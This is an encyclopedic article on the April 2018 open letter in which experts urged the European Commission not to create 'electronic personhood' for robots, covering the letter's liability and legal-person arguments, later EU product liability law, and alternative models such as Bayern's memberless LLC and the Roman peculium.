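# The April 2018 expert open letter to the European Commission against electronic personhood

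## What the letter responded to, who wrote it and who signed it

In April 2018, more than 150 experts in robotics, artificial intelligence, law, medicine and ethics published an open letter to the European Commission, the executive of the European Union. They asked it not to take up a suggestion by the European Parliament that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons", liable for the damage they cause. Nathalie Nevejans, a French law lecturer, drafted the letter and led the campaign for signatures. She had advised the Parliament against the idea in 2016.

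A legal person is anything that the law treats as able to hold rights and duties of its own, to sue and to be sued. Human beings are legal persons, called natural persons, and so are companies and associations, which are called legal entities. *Europe divided over robot 'personhood'* (Delcker, 2018), a report for Politico, traced the concept to the 13th century, when Pope Innocent IV granted personhood to monasteries. Its everyday use is in civil liability, the duty to compensate someone for damage. If a delivery company is liable when its van hits a cyclist, the cyclist claims against the company, which pays out of its own money. Electronic personhood would put a robot in the company's place.

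The Parliament could not have brought this about by itself. In the EU, the Commission proposes laws, which the Parliament and the member states' governments then amend and adopt. Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the Parliament request a proposal, but the Commission may decline if it gives its reasons. Such a resolution is therefore not binding, but it does put an idea before the Commission, which is why the signatories wrote to the Commission and not to the Parliament. According to The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*, the addressees included the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker.

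### Paragraph 59(f)

The Parliament adopted its resolution on civil law rules for robotics on 16 February 2017. In paragraph 59 it asked the Commission, when assessing the impact of a future law, to "explore, analyse and consider the implications of all possible legal solutions". Six examples followed. Five of them concern money:

- compulsory insurance, like that for cars
- a compensation fund for damage that no insurance covers
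- limited liability for makers, programmers, owners and users who pay into a fund or insure jointly
- a choice between one general fund and a separate fund for each category of robot
- a public register linking each robot to its fund

The sixth, paragraph 59(f), raises the possibility of "a specific legal status for robots in the long run", under which at least the most advanced autonomous robots could become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". It adds that electronic personality could "possibly" apply wherever robots make autonomous decisions or deal independently with third parties.

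Three paragraphs earlier, in paragraph 56, the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the committee text that went to the vote, states that for the present "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot". Much of the later debate overlooked this sentence. The Parliament's position was that humans are liable now and that the Commission should study, among other things, whether robots should be liable later. The European Parliament (2017) had said much the same in a press interview that January, where it presented a "limited" electronic personality as one option for the Commission to look into.

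The press was less careful. Gizmodo wrote of "a proposed EU law", though there was none, and Cuddy wrote of "plans to grant robots legal status" in the Euronews report *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*.

Still, 59(f) reflects a concern the committee had already raised in its opening recitals, where it asserted that once a robot can take autonomous decisions, "the traditional rules will not suffice" to identify who must pay. This is the alleged liability gap, in which a robot causes damage and no human or company is liable for it. Anyone who believes in the gap has a reason to go further than insurance, and the letter's technical argument is directed against that belief.

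The idea was also bolder at first. The European Parliament's *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (31 May 2016), which the Luxembourg member Mady Delvaux prepared for the Legal Affairs Committee, envisaged electronic persons "with specific rights and obligations", including the duty to make good damage. It lacked the later qualifiers "in the long run" and "possibly". Its compensation fund was to receive payments made to robots for their services, which comes close to giving the robot an income. It also contained the principle that the more a robot can learn or act by itself, the lower the responsibility of other parties should be. By January 2017 the committee had reversed that principle, so that a trainer's responsibility would increase with the robot's learning capability or autonomy and with the length of its training. The committee had also added the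 sentence keeping responsibility with humans for the present.

The duty to pay damages stayed in 59(f). It is less clear whether the cut removed rights from the idea or only from the wording, because a robot that must pay damages needs something to pay with. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (Lima, Kim and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attitudes to robot rights, lists a right to hold assets as one proposed answer to that problem.

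In the same paper, Lima and colleagues mistakenly date the open letter to 2017 and credit it with softening the draft's language into "a specific legal status". The letter came more than a year after the Parliament settled the final wording, and that phrase was in the draft from the beginning. If outside pressure did soften the text, it came from elsewhere. Fortune (2016) reported one objection in June 2016, from the VDMA, a German industry association representing companies such as Siemens and the robot maker Kuka, which found the draft proposals too complicated and too early.

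### How Nevejans came to write it

While the draft was going through the Parliament, the Legal Affairs Committee had its own study, written by Nevejans. *Roboethics principles and policies in Europe and North America* confirms that the committee commissioned it. The study called legal personality for robots "as unhelpful as it is inappropriate", as quoted in *Robots might have 'electronic persons' status under future EU laws*, a news report by the law firm Pinsent Masons. Nevejans wrote that the idea's advocates had a fanciful picture of the robot, taken from novels and cinema. She argued that electronic personhood would assign rights and obligations to a mere tool, blur the line between the living and the inert, and probably end up demoting humankind to the rank of a machine.

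The committee softened the idea and kept it. The Parliament then voted it through.

A year later Nevejans turned to the Commission. In her call for signatures in *AI and Robotics*, she introduced herself as a lecturer at the University of Artois, a member of the ethics committee of the CNRS (France's national research centre) and the author of a 1,232-page treatise on the law and ethics of civil robotics (Nevejans, 2018). She warned that the Commission was drafting its first communication on a strategy for AI and robotics, which "could include a legal personality for autonomous robots". She had therefore written an open letter "on the model of Elon Musk's to fight against this drift". She did not say which of Musk's letters she meant, but it was presumably the 2017 one in which he and many other industry leaders warned a United Nations conference about autonomous weapons.

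By then the letter had more than 100 signatories. The copy of the call on the website of SIDO, a technology trade show in Lyon, is dated October 2018, but Nevejans must have written the call before April, because it describes the letter as still to be sent ("will be sent").

She described the Parliament's resolution as "proposing the adoption of the legal personality of robots", which is stronger than a request to explore an option. She also reproduced 59(f) in full under her signature, so her colleagues could check the wording. The French version may be part of the reason for her description. The English text of the paragraph has "legal status", but the French text, judging by the translation in UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?*, has a "legal personality" specific to robots. A French lawyer reading that would have had less reason to think the Parliament was being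 tentative.

### The signatories

Nevejans wrote the letter in March 2018, according to *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), a post on Utrecht University's RENFORCE Blog. The letter is dated 5 April, according to the technology news site TechSPARK. Politico obtained it and published a story on 11 April, the day before the letter became public.

How many people signed depends on when one looked, because the letter's website went on accepting names:

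| When | Signatories | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April 2018 | 156, from 14 countries | Delcker |
| Soon after publication | 220 | UP' Magazine |
| 8 June 2018 | 257 | RENFORCE Blog |

A legal paper, *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), reports 285 signatories, based on a visit to the campaign's website in September 2025. So the campaign gained about a hundred names in its first two months and fewer than thirty in the next seven years. None of these numbers measures opinion in the field, because Nevejans was asking for support and nobody was collecting signatures against the letter.

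Who signed the letter matters more than how many did, since it makes claims about what robots can do. Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield and a co-founder of the Foundation for Responsible Robotics, signed it. Gizmodo also named Raja Chatila, a former president of the Robotics and Automation Society of the IEEE, the international engineers' association. Sanja Dogramadzi, who works on medical robots at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, told TechSPARK that "creators of AI are solely responsible for its actions". Organisations could also sign. Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital-rights group, did so through its president, Elpida Vamvaka, and shared the link with its readers. The signatories also included lawyers, ethicists, health specialists and heads of companies, and The Irish Times lists political leaders as well.

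Sharkey objected because he was suspicious of the industry. He told Delcker that the Parliament's position was "a slimy way of manufacturers getting out of their responsibility". Delcker reported that some manufacturers did favour electronic personhood, but the German association's 2016 complaint is evidence against the view that the industry had asked for it for its own benefit.

One signatory gave reasons at length in the Utrecht blog post. The letter had prompted researchers at Utrecht to hold a seminar on 28 May 2018. Sybe de Vries asked whether the EU had the power to make robots into persons. It might rely on Article 114 of the treaty, which allows it to harmonise national laws for the internal market and which the Parliament had named as the basis for the law it wanted. But a whole new civil law regime would be hard to build on that article. Roeland de Bruijn and Madeleine de Cock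 Buning pointed out that people can still trace the human involvement in what a robot does. Janneke Gerards saw deep conceptual difficulties in giving robots rights, even if people wished to.

The post's writer also worried about the word "autonomous". The Parliament had defined a robot's autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out independently of external control or influence. The writer objected that on a loose reading even the Game of Life, a mathematical toy in which cells on a grid switch on and off by a few fixed rules, takes decisions, while on a strict reading no robot qualifies, because somebody had to build it. The writer ends by deciding to sign, arguing that the Parliament should have drafted 59(f) more cautiously and after "much more thorough studies on robotics".

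That position is milder than the letter's, since one can hold it and still think that electronic personhood might make sense some day. It is also awkward, because the Parliament did have a study, which rejected electronic personhood.

### What the letter contains

The short letter opens by welcoming European rules on robotics and AI as a way to keep citizens safe while fostering innovation, quotes 59(f) with concern, and then makes two numbered claims. The first is that lawmakers must consider the technology's economic, legal, societal and ethical impact without haste or bias, with the "benefit to all humanity" guiding the rules. The second makes the main argument against electronic personhood. The signatories wrote that the idea rests on the mistaken assertion that liability for damage would be impossible to prove, which overrates today's robots. They also rejected a legal personality for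 robots, whether based on the natural person, the legal entity or the trust (an arrangement in which one party manages property for another's benefit). *Tool or Colleague?* quotes the English wording, which calls such a personality "inappropriate whatever the legal status model".

The letter closes with two demands. The EU should promote its AI and robotics industry in a way that limits risks to health and safety, with the protection of robot users and third parties central to every provision. It should also create an "actionable framework" for innovative and reliable robotics, to benefit Europe's peoples and the common market. These demands are easy to agree with but give a legislator little to work on. The signatories named no liability rule they preferred, and they did not mention insurance or compensation funds, the subject of the other five options in paragraph 59.

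This description follows the text that UP' Magazine printed, in English translated from French. That text does not quite match what others reported. Cuddy quoted the letter as saying that an electronic person would be "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic". Daily Sabah's *Giving robots legal status breaches human rights, experts warn EU* (2018) did too, but the two stories are so similar that they probably count as one source. UP' Magazine's version doesn't contain that line. It also lacks a reference to a 2017 report on robot ethics by a UNESCO commission, which *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* places in the letter along with the remark that calling machines persons is "highly counter-intuitive". Perhaps the campaign's website carried a longer text, or journalists worked from an accompanying statement.

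Politico's story differs from the letter on a point that matters more for the argument. Delcker reported that the signatories considered the EU's existing civil law rules sufficient to deal with liability. The printed letter does not make that claim, and its opening sentence suggests otherwise by calling for the creation of European rules. The signatories did deny that liability would be impossible to prove, but they could do so and still think the rules of 2018 needed repair.

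## The argument that robots were overrated and humans could still be held liable

The signatories' technical argument takes up two sentences of the letter. Spelled out, it runs like this:

1. The case for making "autonomous", "unpredictable" and "self-learning" robots into electronic persons rests on the assertion that liability for the damage they cause would be impossible to prove.
2. People believe this because they overrate robots, have only a superficial grasp of unpredictability and self-learning, and take their picture of robots from science fiction and press announcements.
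3. So the assertion is false.
4. So the case for electronic personhood fails.

In the English wording that The Irish Times quoted, the signatories blame "an overvaluation of the actual capabilities of even the most advanced robots". In UP' Magazine's version, they are slightly more cautious about the influence of science fiction, which they call only probable.

Even if lawmakers overrated robots, it doesn't follow that victims could still hold humans liable. A lawmaker whose ideas about robots come from films may still be right that victims will struggle in court. The signatories didn't explain how a victim would prove a claim, which they needed to do to show otherwise.

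Step 1 is not quite fair to the Parliament either. Its members had worried that the traditional rules would not identify who must pay, which could be true even when everybody agrees on what happened in an accident. "Impossible to prove" is a complaint about evidence, which a victim could lack even when the rules do identify who must pay.

The printed letter doesn't name the press announcements, but an obvious candidate is Sophia, a humanoid robot that first appeared in March 2016 and that Sharkey discussed with Delcker. Saudi Arabia made Sophia a citizen, the United Nations gave it a title, and Sophia opened the Munich Security Conference in 2018. Sharkey didn't object to show robots as such, but he thought it "very, very dangerous" to bring one before the UN, because lawmakers are not engineers and have no reason to doubt what they see.

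Sophia cannot explain paragraph 59(f), though. The Legal Affairs Committee set up its robotics working group in 2015, and Saudi Arabia granted the robot citizenship in October 2017, eight months after the Parliament's vote. The committee's draft contains better evidence for the signatories. One recital treats Asimov's Laws, which Isaac Asimov invented for the robots in his stories, as directed at the designers, producers and operators of real robots. In *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, her study for the committee, Nevejans (2016) objected that Asimov had kept the laws vague for the sake of his plots and that they could not serve as legal principles.

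But a robot's capabilities have little to do with how hard it is to prove who should pay. Suppose a gas boiler explodes after three firms have serviced it, and the fire destroys the valve. The boiler made no decisions, yet the householder may never find out which firm to sue. A self-driving car is far more autonomous, but if it keeps a full log, engineers may find within a day that its software mistook a cyclist for a shadow. So the signatories could have been right about liability even if they underestimated robots. A court could still order the company that sold a robot to pay, even if the robot were as clever as the ones in films.

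Nevejans had conceded in 2016 that robots that learn are an exception. She wrote that when a robot can learn by itself, it may be harder to establish what caused the damage, and that whole chapters of civil liability law might need rethinking. But she denied that this was a reason to hold the robot responsible. She argued that only "a physical person" should be liable, with insurance as backing. She can't have meant to exempt companies, since she also lists producers among those who should pay.

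Her suggestions about who should pay are more concrete than anything in the letter. The designer or producer should be liable for errors in design or production, and the user or owner for damage the robot does in use or while still learning. If the robot runs open-source software, whoever programmed the harmful application should in principle be liable. She also considered a robot hired by a series of shops, each of which teaches it something, so that nobody can tell whose teaching caused the harm. The firm that hired it out would then be liable unless the evidence points elsewhere, so compensation would not depend on proving which shop was responsible. She thought that insurance, perhaps combined with a compensation fund, would serve victims far better than personhood.

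### A care robot injures a visitor

An example with invented figures shows where the gap is. An elderly woman who lives alone is slow to reach the door, and over some months her care robot learns from her to hurry when the bell rings. One day it collides with a visitor while hurrying to the door, and he breaks his hip. His losses come to €100,000.

Suppose first that a sensor was faulty when the robot left the factory. Under the EU's 1985 product liability directive, which was in force when the signatories wrote, the manufacturer pays the €100,000 if the visitor proves his damage, the defect and the link between them. He doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless.

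If the sensor worked but the woman had switched off a speed limit against the manual's instructions, she is liable for her carelessness. If she has liability insurance, her insurer pays.

Liability is hard to assign when every part worked as designed, the woman followed the manual, and nobody foresaw what the robot would learn. The visitor can argue that a robot which learns to run into people is not as safe as the public may expect. But under the 1985 directive, the manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, or that nobody could have discovered it given the scientific knowledge of the time. If the manufacturer succeeds, the visitor may have to bear the €100,000 himself, because the woman did nothing wrong.

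This is the liability gap, and it is real but narrow. *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, 2019), a report by independent experts for the Commission, describes a similar case in which a hospital's surgical robot injures a patient. Nobody could have foreseen the malfunction, and it has nothing to do with the robot's condition on delivery. The experts thought it inconsistent to leave that patient without compensation when the hospital would have to pay for a human surgeon's comparable misconduct. They also noted that some member states have fairly broad rules of strict liability. In France, for example, whoever has a thing in their keeping is liable for the damage it does, so a French visitor might well recover his money from the woman. That may be part of why a French lawyer found the gap unconvincing.

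If the robot were an electronic person and alone liable, it would owe the visitor €100,000 but own only what somebody had given it. If the law required the manufacturer to deposit €20,000, the visitor would get €20,000. If the law required insurance, he might recover the full amount, but the insurer would pay it and some human or company would have paid the premiums. The same policy could just as well have covered the woman or the manufacturer.

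Letting the robot earn money doesn't change this. If the woman paid it €200 a month for its services, its account would take more than 41 years to reach €100,000, and all of the money would have come from her.

The expert group made the same point. It accepted that a legal person could in theory have duties but no rights, but it saw no practical use in a legal person without assets. If a car, for example, had assets that matched the cover victims already have, making it a person would be "a mere formality". If its assets were smaller, victims would seek compensation from whoever benefits from the car.

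### Whether personhood would shield manufacturers

In the case of the faulty sensor, the visitor could sue a solvent manufacturer. If the robot were liable instead, he could recover only its €20,000 deposit, losing €80,000 that the manufacturer would otherwise have paid. Nevejans raised this objection with Delcker: "By adopting legal personhood, we are going to erase the responsibility of manufacturers." Sharkey later explained his own complaint about manufacturers to Raconteur, a business magazine, saying that humans are responsible for what code produces because the code understands nothing of what it has done.

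The printed letter doesn't mention the danger of shielding manufacturers. That is a pity, because this argument holds however capable robots become, which makes it better than the argument that robots are overrated.

Legal scholarship already had a more careful version of this argument in 2017, based on what happens when lawmakers create a new kind of legal person without considering who will pay its debts. Courts can sometimes hold the people who control an artificial person liable, which lawyers call piercing the veil, but they seldom do. The cautionary example is the International Tin Council, which a group of states had set up as a separate legal person. It ran up large debts in the tin market and could not pay them when the price of tin collapsed in the 1980s. Its creditors sued the member states in the English courts and lost, because their contracts were with the Council and no precedent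 allowed the judges to hold the states liable.

A robot could be worse still. Once it is in operation, there may be nobody directing it whom a court could hold liable by piercing the corporate veil. Its owner could empty its account before a victim sued, and the threat of prison can't deter a robot.

The argument assumes that the robot's liability would replace everyone else's, but paragraph 59(f) contains no such rule. If the visitor could sue both the robot and the manufacturer, he would lose nothing, and the robot's deposit would in effect be a small compensation fund. The concern applies better to the May 2016 draft, which included the principle, later dropped, that the more autonomous a robot is, the less responsible other parties are. Still, 59(f) did not rule out restoring that principle.

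Delcker's article also quotes a supporter of robot personhood, Stefania Lucchetti, a corporate lawyer in Milan. She asked who should be responsible when an algorithm makes an autonomous decision. She thought that the existing model, in which the manufacturer, the owner or both are liable, would no longer work once robots were fully autonomous, and that the EU should then give them some sort of personality "like companies have". She added that this would not make a robot conscious or able to marry. Supporters wanted to combine personhood with compulsory insurance, perhaps funded by wealth the robot built up.

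Lucchetti's proposal would help victims in a way that the signatories ignored. Several firms may have built, trained, updated and serviced a robot, and a victim could sue the insured robot without having to work out which of them was at fault. But this benefit comes from the insurance, and the law can provide it without creating a new legal person. Motor insurance, for example, attaches to a car without making the car a legal person. The expert group also suggested that where several firms jointly provide a system and the victim can show that some part of it caused the damage, but not which part, all of them should be liable for the whole sum and sort out the shares among themselves.

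### What the law provides in late 2026

The expert group agreed with the signatories about personhood. The group saw "currently no need" for it, because the harm that even fully autonomous systems cause can generally be traced to risks for which existing persons can be held responsible. Where harm can't be traced this way, the group preferred new laws directed at individuals. It cited the open letter only as evidence that the Parliament's idea had been controversial.

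They were much more worried about proof. They thought national laws gave victims at least basic protection, but that the technology's complexity, self-learning and limited predictability could make claims unreasonably hard to win. They recommended that producers build in logging, and that courts presume that a missing log would have supported the victim's claim. They also wanted to abolish the manufacturer's defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. They rejected electronic personhood but shared much of the concern behind it, which is a more defensible position than the letter's.

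EU lawmakers then adopted much of this advice. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 directive. Software now counts as a product, whether on a device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. One recital, which applies almost directly to the care robot, states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes.

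The articles, as published by the Council of the European Union (2024), help the visitor in several ways. A court must consider the robot's ability to learn when it decides whether the robot was defective. The manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale if the cause was software still within its control. Being able to send updates is enough for control. The manufacturer also owes the visitor just as much if someone else, such as the woman, contributed to the accident.

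The visitor still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once his claim looks plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective. If the evidence is still too complex for him after disclosure, he only has to show that a defect, or its link to his injury, is likely. He doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The manufacturer may then try to rebut the presumption.

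One gap remains because lawmakers, against the expert group's advice, kept the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, though they allowed member states to remove it for particular kinds of product. Whether this defence would protect the care robot's manufacturer depends on how the defect is described. The manufacturer could argue that nobody could have known this robot would learn to charge at the doorbell, but the visitor could answer that engineers have long known that learning systems pick up bad habits.

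No court has had to choose between them, because the new rules are only now taking effect. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, they cover products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still governs robots sold before then.

The 2024 directive covers manufacturers and others in the supply chain, so a victim who blames a careless user, such as a care company that ignored warnings about its robot, still depends largely on national law. In September 2022 the Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped such victims, but it failed. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, courts would have presumed a causal link unless the defendant rebutted it, and could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems.

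In February 2025 the Commission announced that it expected to withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement", which Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) takes to mean agreement among the member states. In May the Parliament's internal market committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary. The official notice of withdrawal followed on 6 October 2025, as EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) records.

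The signatories' claim that humans and companies can be held liable is easier to defend now than when they made it, because lawmakers took the difficulty of proof seriously and worked on it.

### What machines can do in late 2026

The claim about capabilities has held up less well, at least for software. In 2018 Delcker wrote that the best systems each excelled in one narrow field, such as playing Go or recognising images, and that robots with all-round humanlike abilities were decades away. Today a single general-purpose model can converse, interpret images and write programs. Companies sell agents built on such models that carry out whole tasks without needing approval at each step. Anyone who opposed electronic personhood only because AI was narrow would have to reconsider.

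Physical robots, the subject of paragraph 59(f), have changed less. Oliver Brock, a roboticist in Berlin, argues in the Science of Intelligence's *Robots that dance, but can’t pour juice* that the humanoids doing backflips and kung fu in popular videos mostly perform movements programmed in advance. He says such a robot will still struggle to pour a glass of juice in an unfamiliar kitchen. Brock is one researcher, and his scepticism about language models is harder to share. But his complaint about robots in ordinary homes, where the care robot would have to work, is much the same as the signatories' complaint about Sophia.

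Software agents also do a different kind of damage. They are unlikely to injure anyone and more likely to send a payment to the wrong account or buy the wrong shares. Under the 2024 directive, a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for purely financial loss, which customers must try to recover under contract or national law. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive with the approach of JPMorgan, which leaves its customers to bear the losses caused by its AI agent.

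The 2024 directive may also fail to cover some harm caused by tests before a commercial release, because a manufacturer has a defence if it has neither put the product on the market nor put it into service. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reported that recent incidents with AI agents had sharpened the dispute over who is responsible for harm, including harm during such tests.

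By late October 2026, members of the European Parliament were arguing over whether to bring back AI liability rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quoted a Green member as saying, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." Electronic personhood would do little for a customer whose AI agent has lost their savings. The customer could sue the agent, but its account would hold only money that someone, possibly the customer, had paid into it.

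## The argument that no existing kind of legal person fits a robot

The signatories rejected three models of legal personhood for robots: the natural person, the legal entity and the trust. Their case does not depend on how capable robots are. They gave each model only a few sentences, so much of the reasoning has to come from other sources, mainly Nevejans's 2016 study.

### The natural person

In UP' Magazine's version, a robot whose legal status was modelled on that of a natural person would have human rights, such as the rights to dignity, integrity, remuneration and citizenship. The signatories thought this would contradict the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights.

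The signatories didn't explain where the contradiction lies. Neither text forbids a state to give rights to non-humans, and the Convention contains no right to wages or citizenship. Presumably they feared that robots' rights would compete with people's. Nevejans had suggested in 2016 that a robot working in a hostile environment could refuse to cross a dangerous zone, a farm robot could demand leave, and a care robot could demand a salary before looking after anyone. She asked why anybody would buy such a machine.

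Legal persons don't all have the same rights and duties, so these absurd results don't follow. A newborn child can own a house but can't sell it, while a company can sell a house but can't marry or vote. New Zealand made the Whanganui river a legal person in 2017 without entitling it to a pension. *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems* (Mocanu, 2022) draws on the bundle theory from legal philosophy, which treats personhood as a cluster of separate elements, none of them necessary or sufficient by itself. These elements include holding claims against others and performing legal acts.

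Companies even hold some rights under the Convention. Article 1 of its first protocol protects the possessions of "every natural or legal person". Ugo Pagallo, a legal philosopher in Turin who answered the letter within months, plays this down in *Apples, oranges, robots* (2018), writing that most companies in the EU, unlike American ones, have no privacy rights or freedom of speech of their own. That is too strong, since the Strasbourg court accepted in 1990 that a Swiss company, Autronic, could rely on freedom of expression. But he is right more broadly that how many rights a company has varies from one legal system to another, so lawmakers can choose.

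Nevejans also wrote her examples to criticize the Parliament's draft, which included the phrase "specific rights". By 2018 the examples no longer matched paragraph 59(f), the text she and her co-signatories opposed.

The worry is partly justified, because a robot that pays damages needs assets, and the first protocol, as worded, would protect those assets against the state. But every limited company already has the same protection.

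A more serious worry is that when a legislature creates a legal person for commercial reasons, it can't be sure what rights courts will later add. Avila Negri (2021), in *Robot as Legal Person*, recalls that in 2014 the US Supreme Court let Hobby Lobby, a chain of craft shops, invoke religious freedom to avoid paying for some contraceptives for its employees.

Whether that would happen to robots may depend on why lawmakers made them persons. Bertolini and Episcopo's *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?* distinguishes "ontological" reasons, which hold that robots should be legal subjects because of what they are, from "functional" ones, which hold that treating them as subjects would be useful, for instance to keep a sum of money separate. Only ontological reasons invite further rights that protect the robot's own interests. Paragraph 59(f) gives a functional reason, compensation, but the signatories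 had some cause to be suspicious because it reserves the status for the most sophisticated robots, as if their sophistication entitled them to it.

### The company

The signatories objected to the second model because a legal entity has natural persons who represent and direct it, whereas a robot has none.

This is hard to reconcile with their technical argument, which depends on there being humans behind the robot who can be held liable. They could answer that a robot's maker or owner doesn't represent it the way a director represents a company. But lawmakers could then require every owner to register a representative.

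Nevejans made the argument more fully in her study. She wrote that a company is a legal fiction that works only because a human acts for it. If a human also acts for the robot, the new status adds complexity but achieves nothing. If no human does, the robot itself must be the legal actor, which she thought impossible for a machine without consciousness or a will of its own.

The first half of this dilemma is incomplete. Suppose a baker turns her bakery into a company and is its only owner and director. She runs it as before, but the change is useful because the company's creditors normally can't take her house if the business fails. Bertolini and Episcopo similarly argue that a company is useful even if everything it does could be described as a set of contracts between people. To show that electronic personhood is pointless, Nevejans needs her further claim that insurance and a compensation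 fund would serve victims better. That practical claim is plausible, but it may hold for some robots and not others.

The second half runs into the work of Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, started from the fact that Bitcoin lets software do business on its own account, without a bank. He proposed to house such software in a limited liability company, or LLC, a flexible American form whose owners are called members and set its rules in an operating agreement. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, gives the recipe in four steps:

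1. A founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it does whatever a particular program decides.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC the machinery that runs the program and any intellectual property it needs.
4. The founder leaves.

If this works, it creates a company that has no members but can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The program doesn't have to be sophisticated. Bayern's examples include a broker of cloud computing, and he suggests that the founder could put a lawyer on retainer to answer any lawsuits. He sets aside constitutional rights because he is concerned only with the capacity to do ordinary legal business.

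The fourth step is the disputed one. Matthew Scherer, another American lawyer, objected that courts would not let an LLC carry on after its only member had left. Bayern replied that the founder could instead create two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and then leave both. On the University of Oxford's law faculty blog, Bayern (2019) asked how an LLC with no members differs from one with thousands who can act only if they all agree. Probably only one state would need to allow the arrangement, because American states generally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state where its founder set it up.

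In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki accepted that Bayern had "demonstrated" the technique, but Bayern quotes him as warning that human survival may depend on rejecting Bayern's premises.

The letter was about European law, though, which is less permissive. In *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (2017), Bayern, Burri and colleagues applied the idea to the German GmbH, the usual form for a small company. A GmbH needs a member when it is formed but can lose its last one later, for example by inheriting its own shares from its sole owner. The German jurist Max Hachenburg argued in 1915 that such a company could go on indefinitely. Most German scholars disagree, and accept a GmbH without members only for a transitional period before it is dissolved.

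One of their reasons, which is close to the signatories', is that a company without members has no body that can make decisions. Bayern and colleagues reply that this reason is much weaker once an autonomous system can make those decisions. Even so, the managing director of a GmbH must be a natural person, so the software would need a human to sign for it. The signatories' sentence was a fair description of German company law.

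Bayern does show that lawmakers chose to require humans and could reverse that choice, so Nevejans's "impossible" was too strong. But Bayern's scheme helps the case for electronic personhood less than it seems to. In the third step the founder transfers the machinery to the company, so if the program runs a robot, the legal person is the company, which owns the robot as it might own a van. And a company without members has no owner with a reason to put in more money after an accident. If such a company owned the care robot that broke the visitor's hip, the visitor could claim against whatever the company had in the bank, and he would have the same trouble as with an underfunded electronic person.

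Avila Negri also argues that supporters of electronic personhood are wrong to treat the company as a model that works well and only needs copying. Limited liability moves risk onto other people, and only some of them can protect themselves. A bank can renegotiate its terms with a risky company, but people whose land a mining company has polluted never negotiated with it at all. Most people injured by robots have likewise never negotiated over the risk. He also objects that one abstract "person" would cover surgical robots, delivery robots and companions for the elderly, which cause different kinds of harm and need different rules. Lawmakers who want to set money aside for victims can create a fund without creating a new legal person to own it.

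This suggests that the corporate model would fit a robot but would have the same faults it has with companies, which is a better objection than the letter's claim that the model doesn't fit. A supporter of electronic personhood could reply that societies put up with these faults because companies raise capital and employ people, but would then have to explain what robots could do as legal persons that they couldn't do as property.

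### The trust and the Roman peculium

The signatories objected that the trust is extremely complex and demands specialised skills, that it would not settle who is liable, and that it would still need a human trustee as a last resort to manage the robot.

The first complaint may reflect a French point of view. In France only financial institutions and lawyers may act as trustee of a *fiducie*, while in England trusts hold ordinary pensions and family homes. The second is sound, because a trust can hold money for victims, but somebody else has to decide when they may claim it and how much the trust should contain.

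The third complaint about the trust is hard to reconcile with the objection to the company. The letter rejects the company model because a robot has no human behind it, then rejects the trust model because a trust would still need one. The two objections fit together only as the halves of Nevejans's dilemma, which the signatories left out. It is also odd to list the trust among legal persons, because in English law it isn't one. The trustee owns the property and is the one who sues or is sued.

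Pagallo calls the list "incomplete" and adds an older device, the *peculium* of Roman law. This was money or other property that the head of a household granted to an enslaved person or to a son under his authority. An enslaved person was legally a thing but could trade with the peculium, and the master's liability for the resulting debts was generally limited to its value. This protected masters from ruin and gave trading partners something to claim against.

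In a modern version, a shopkeeper might give a purchasing robot a fund of €10,000. If the robot ordered €30,000 of goods that the shop couldn't use, the supplier could recover €10,000, and the shopkeeper would lose no more than that. If a public register showed the size of the fund, the supplier could check it before accepting the order.

Pagallo uses the peculium to separate three positions that a robot could occupy in law. It could be a legal person, with rights and duties of its own. It could be an accountable agent, whose dealings create rights and obligations, typically for somebody else. Or it could be merely a source of other people's responsibility, as a dog is for its owner. He thinks both sides confuse the first two positions, and he finds it unclear which of them the Parliament meant. An agent needn't be a legal person. He notes that the European Union acted for almost two decades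 before it had legal personality. His companion paper, *Vital, Sophia, and Co* (2018), mentions Tieto, a Finnish company that in 2016 appointed a program to a management team and said the program would be able to vote. He writes that this might make sense without making robots citizens.

So the signatories overlooked an option, but Pagallo agrees with their main conclusion. He recommends dropping full legal personhood for robots in the medium term and testing forms of accountability such as the peculium, on the model of the special zones where Japan tries out robots.

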